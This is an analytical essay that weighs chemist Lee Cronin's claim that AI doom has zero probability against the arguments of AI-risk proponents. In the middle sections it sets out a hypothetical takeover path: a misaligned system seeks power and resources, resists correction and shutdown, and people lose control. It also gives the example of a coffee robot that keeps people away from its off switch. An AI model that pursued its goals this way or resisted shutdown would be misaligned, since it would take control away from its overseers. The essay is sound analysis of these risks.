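Cronin objected to P(doom), the probability that a person gives for AI causing an existential catastrophe. He said scientists can calculate the probability of an asteroid hitting the Earth because it has happened before and they know how gravity pulls asteroids in. For example, one impact in 66 million years on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs suggests a chance of about one in 660,000 per century. He argued that nobody can calculate a similar probability for AGI because it has no known mechanism.

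Cronin then made up a rival danger called AG, for anti-gravity. Someone might discover anti-gravity, the atmosphere would float away, and everyone would die. People don't worry about this because they know of no way it could happen, and Cronin knows of no way AI doom could happen either. He doesn't think people who believe in AI doom are malicious, but he thinks they are starting something like a new religion.

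Cronin uses "mechanism" to mean both a way for AGI to exist and a way for it to kill people. Known physics offers no way to make anti-gravity, but human brains show that matter can be intelligent, and Cronin himself expects AGI eventually. He can still reasonably ask how an AGI would kill people.

The number he gave is harder to defend. He argued that nobody can know the probability, then put it at "0%" and repeated, "Zero." Not knowing the mechanism is a reason to give no number, or a very rough one, whereas a forecast of zero expresses complete certainty. New evidence also can't change a probability of zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old figure by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero times any factor is zero. Cronin probably meant that the risk is too small to bother with, but the asteroid comparison doesn't support that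 either.

Cronin has a better case against the precision of other people's estimates. He recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting an AI catastrophe, put the probability of doom at 95 per cent and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it at 2 per cent, though Cronin warned he had seen Aaronson's figure online and might have it wrong. Shapira put his own at 50 per cent in 2026. People familiar with much the same arguments disagree this widely, so their numbers are summaries of personal judgement rather than measurements.

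Even so, a rough number can be useful. Cronin asked Fridman whether he would get into a lift if someone told him he had a 2 per cent chance of dying in it. Most people would take the stairs without asking how the person had calculated the figure.

### The mechanism that proponents describe

People who predict a catastrophe do offer a mechanism. It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies build a system that can plan and act more effectively than people in most of the areas that give people power, such as science, business and persuasion.
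2. The system pursues a goal that differs from what its makers wanted, because they described the goal badly or because training rewarded behaviour that only looked right.
3. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. The system therefore seeks all of these, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence.
4. People try to correct the system or shut it down, but it can now stop them, perhaps because they already depend on it.
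5. What happens next depends on the system's goal and no longer on what people want. They die, or they permanently lose control of their future.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy used the example of a coffee-fetching robot to answer the suggestion that people could simply turn off a dangerous system. Told to fetch coffee as fast as possible, a robot with AGI smashes through a wall and runs over the cats on its way to the coffee machine. The robot also can't fetch coffee if it is turned off, so its best plan may include keeping people away from the switch. It could do this without a survival instinct, which is one of the things Cronin says AI lacks.

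Cronin mainly objects to step 2, because he holds that intentions come only from people, and his doubts about superintelligence also count against step 1. But step 2 doesn't require intentions in his sense. The coffee robot got its goal from its owner, and the trouble comes from how it pursues that goal.

Shapira defended a broader case against a series of challengers at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026. He claimed that "godlike" artificial superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the goals of the first such systems with human intentions, and that the outcome will be lethal even if they do. If the last claim is right, proving that AI has no aims of its own wouldn't make anyone safe. It is also a much bigger claim than Cronin needs to refute, since a person could reject it and still worry about the coffee robot.

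Cronin's complaint is stronger against steps 4 and 5, where proponents often leave out the details. Fridman supported the idea that a much smarter being would prevail by pointing to what humans have done to other species. Proponents often make the same point with chess, where a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict who will win. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with control of the power stations and the armies, and could switch the system off, so a proponent has to explain how the system overcomes that advantage. Fridman's suggestion that people would gradually hand over control themselves is at least a mechanism, and historians could compare it with how people came to depend on earlier technologies.

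Cronin preferred to attack the most extreme version of the doom argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything into paperclips. "Do the math," he said, arguing that there isn't enough energy or material. But people could lose control of such a system long before it ran short of either. Fridman had already pointed out that a system needn't be smart in every way to do serious damage.

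Shapira is the most persistent of the few people who have published responses to Cronin's interviews under their own names. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* lists an episode from 25 September 2024, five weeks before their debate, in which he spent about three minutes on Cronin while reviewing arguments from Twitter. The same episode has a 16-minute chapter called "How Will AGI Literally Kill Us?", so Shapira evidently considers the demand for a mechanism fair. The Geeky Gadgets article calls Cronin's view of AI "refreshing", but it summarizes the Roth interview without testing his arguments against objections.

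### Catastrophe without agency

Even if Cronin is right that AI systems have no agency and never will, people could still use them to cause a catastrophe. A government or a small group would supply the goal and the judgement, and the system would supply the skill at hacking, persuasion or engineering. Stuxnet, a computer worm, had no agency, yet it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant as its creators intended. Software that could do such work in many fields at once would let a few people do far more damage.

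Cronin's view of intention makes the danger of misuse more important. If all intentions come from people, a more powerful tool gives more power to whoever intends harm. He told Fridman that "we should not let that risk go". His estimate of zero was for "AGI doom", so he may not have meant it to cover misuse.

Fridman tested this claim with the example of an engineered virus. Cronin said that a virus that was too deadly would kill its hosts before it could spread. That depends on how quickly it kills. Before treatment existed, HIV killed almost everyone it infected, yet it spread around the world because people lived with it for years. When Fridman pointed out that a virus would only need to kill humans, not all life, Cronin accepted that a bad actor could engineer "something bad" but said that "we would see it coming" and be able to respond. That might be true, but it depends on good surveillance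 and preparation, so it is a reason to fund them.

Misuse could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. A ruler who could run the police, the army and the censors with AI would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of officials, and might never lose power. Most people would survive but have no say in their future.

Misuse may be easier to stop than a system pursuing its own plans. Human plotters have to recruit helpers, buy equipment and send messages, all of which the police can look for. They can direct only so many systems at once, and most plotters want to stay alive. These are reasons to lower an estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

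The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence coordinated by the Center for AI Safety, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no mechanism or probability, and doesn't distinguish between AI systems that escape control and people who misuse them. Cronin and Shapira discussed the statement on Doom Debates in October 2024 for nearly ten minutes, about four times as long as they spent on P(doom), according to the episode's chapter times. Cronin had told Fridman that the risk was zero, which would make it hard for him to endorse treating it as a priority.

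The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement even though he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he took the statement to mean that AI was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and so worth taking seriously but not panicking about. This is a strange reading of a sentence that mentions extinction, and it gives some support to Cronin's complaint that people talk about catastrophe without settling what they mean.

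### The dangers Cronin accepts

Cronin does worry about AI. He told Fridman he wanted to "go on the record" about fake data and fake users, and wanted "authentic people, authentic data". He also said people need to be careful about using machine learning to manipulate one another. Geeky Gadgets reports similar concerns from 2026, including political propaganda, reinforcement of social biases, and effects on employment and inequality.

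In a written interview with ChemistryViews, Cronin described AI as just a set of mathematical techniques and said he didn't really understand the "fear hype". But he warned that these techniques can generate false data, models and conclusions. He was more specific on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025 (*Transcript of EP 312*), saying that chatbots make things up and that a recipe for a chemical reaction can produce the molecule, do nothing or start a fire. He also objected to filling gaps in chemical data with simulated results, which he doesn't regard as real data.

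Cronin's remedy is a programming language for chemistry that people can formally verify, as engineers do with the software that controls airliners. Chemify uses such a language, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, the danger has the kind of easily followed mechanism he wants from people who predict the end of the world: a chatbot invents a step, a robot carries it out, and the laboratory catches fire.

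Fake data also gives Cronin less reason to be confident that people would see an attack coming. Health officials need reports they can trust to respond to an outbreak, and voters need to know what a dangerous leader has done to remove that leader. If AI fills these sources of information with convincing fakes, people will find it harder to notice other dangers in time. Cronin treats fake data as the real problem and catastrophe as a distraction from it, but fake data could make a catastrophe more likely.

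He also suspects the motives behind some of the warnings. When Fridman said the possible scale of AI's effects was nerve-wracking, Cronin replied that the big companies want people to think that. His "pet theory" was that people in the industry might be talking about AI to cover up the harm that social media had done, particularly to teenagers. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Philip Ball makes the related accusation that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

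Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that is a poor explanation for Shapira's position. He belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that lobbies governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A speaker's motives also have no bearing on whether the coffee robot would let anyone reach its off switch.

### Nuclear weapons

Fridman brought up nuclear weapons as a threat that he thinks people worry about too little. Cronin mainly compared the dread about AI now with the fear of nuclear war that many adults felt when he was growing up in the 1970s and 1980s, which he said was almost as bad. He remembered *Threads*, a terrifying British film about nuclear war.

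Cronin agreed that the world has too many nuclear weapons, but thought that abolishing them might lead to more conventional wars. He suggested working out the smallest number that would prevent war if every country had some, so that everyone had "an equal doomsday switch". Fridman objected that terrorists might accept their own destruction. Cronin then proposed burning the nuclear material for energy and having countries fight in a simulation with real economic penalties, an idea he admitted he had just made up.

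The discussion damages Cronin's position on AI more than he seems to have noticed. He was willing to call a nuclear warhead a doomsday switch even though it has no intentions or intelligence, which implies that a tool can threaten civilisation without having agency.

He also told Fridman, after warning that it would sound ridiculous, that he would really like an AI system to be in charge of world politics because politicians look only at local interests. This was a thought experiment, but it illustrates how step 4 could happen without a fight. People who are tired of their politicians might voluntarily hand important decisions to an AI and then find it very hard to take them back.

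### What he would regulate

Cronin told Fridman that "the whole regulation of AI is nonsensical" and asked why anyone would regulate Excel. He sided with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has compared regulating advanced AI now to regulating jet engines before anyone had invented them. He mainly fears that regulation will stop people generating knowledge, which he thinks has always improved human lives. When people ask him about the consequences of his attempts to create life in the laboratory, he asks about the consequences of not doing it.

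Fridman defended the doomers as a useful influence. He suggested that if a few people put the chance of doom at 95 per cent, society might end up at something like 0.03 per cent and take a sensible amount of care. Cronin was willing to accept that, but he objected to people who don't believe in doom themselves and use it to push for regulation.

He does support some rules, though. He said he was happy for regulators to make sure that the systems he builds, including computer systems, don't help people who intend harm. He also wished the "AI crowd" would learn from chemical and biological weapons, where he sees a consensus that people shouldn't do certain things. His position is easiest to defend as a preference for regulating harmful uses but not research.

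This distinction is hard to maintain for a system that can do many kinds of work. A company can't know what every user will ask of its model, so preventing misuse may mean testing the model before release and limiting who can use its most dangerous abilities. The jet-engine comparison is an argument against detailed rules for machines that don't exist yet, and has little bearing on tests of models that do. Cronin already accepts some limits on access in his own business. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that Chemify keeps its chemical robots in its own facilities partly for security and safety, and that people shouldn't own robots like these outside settings such as research.
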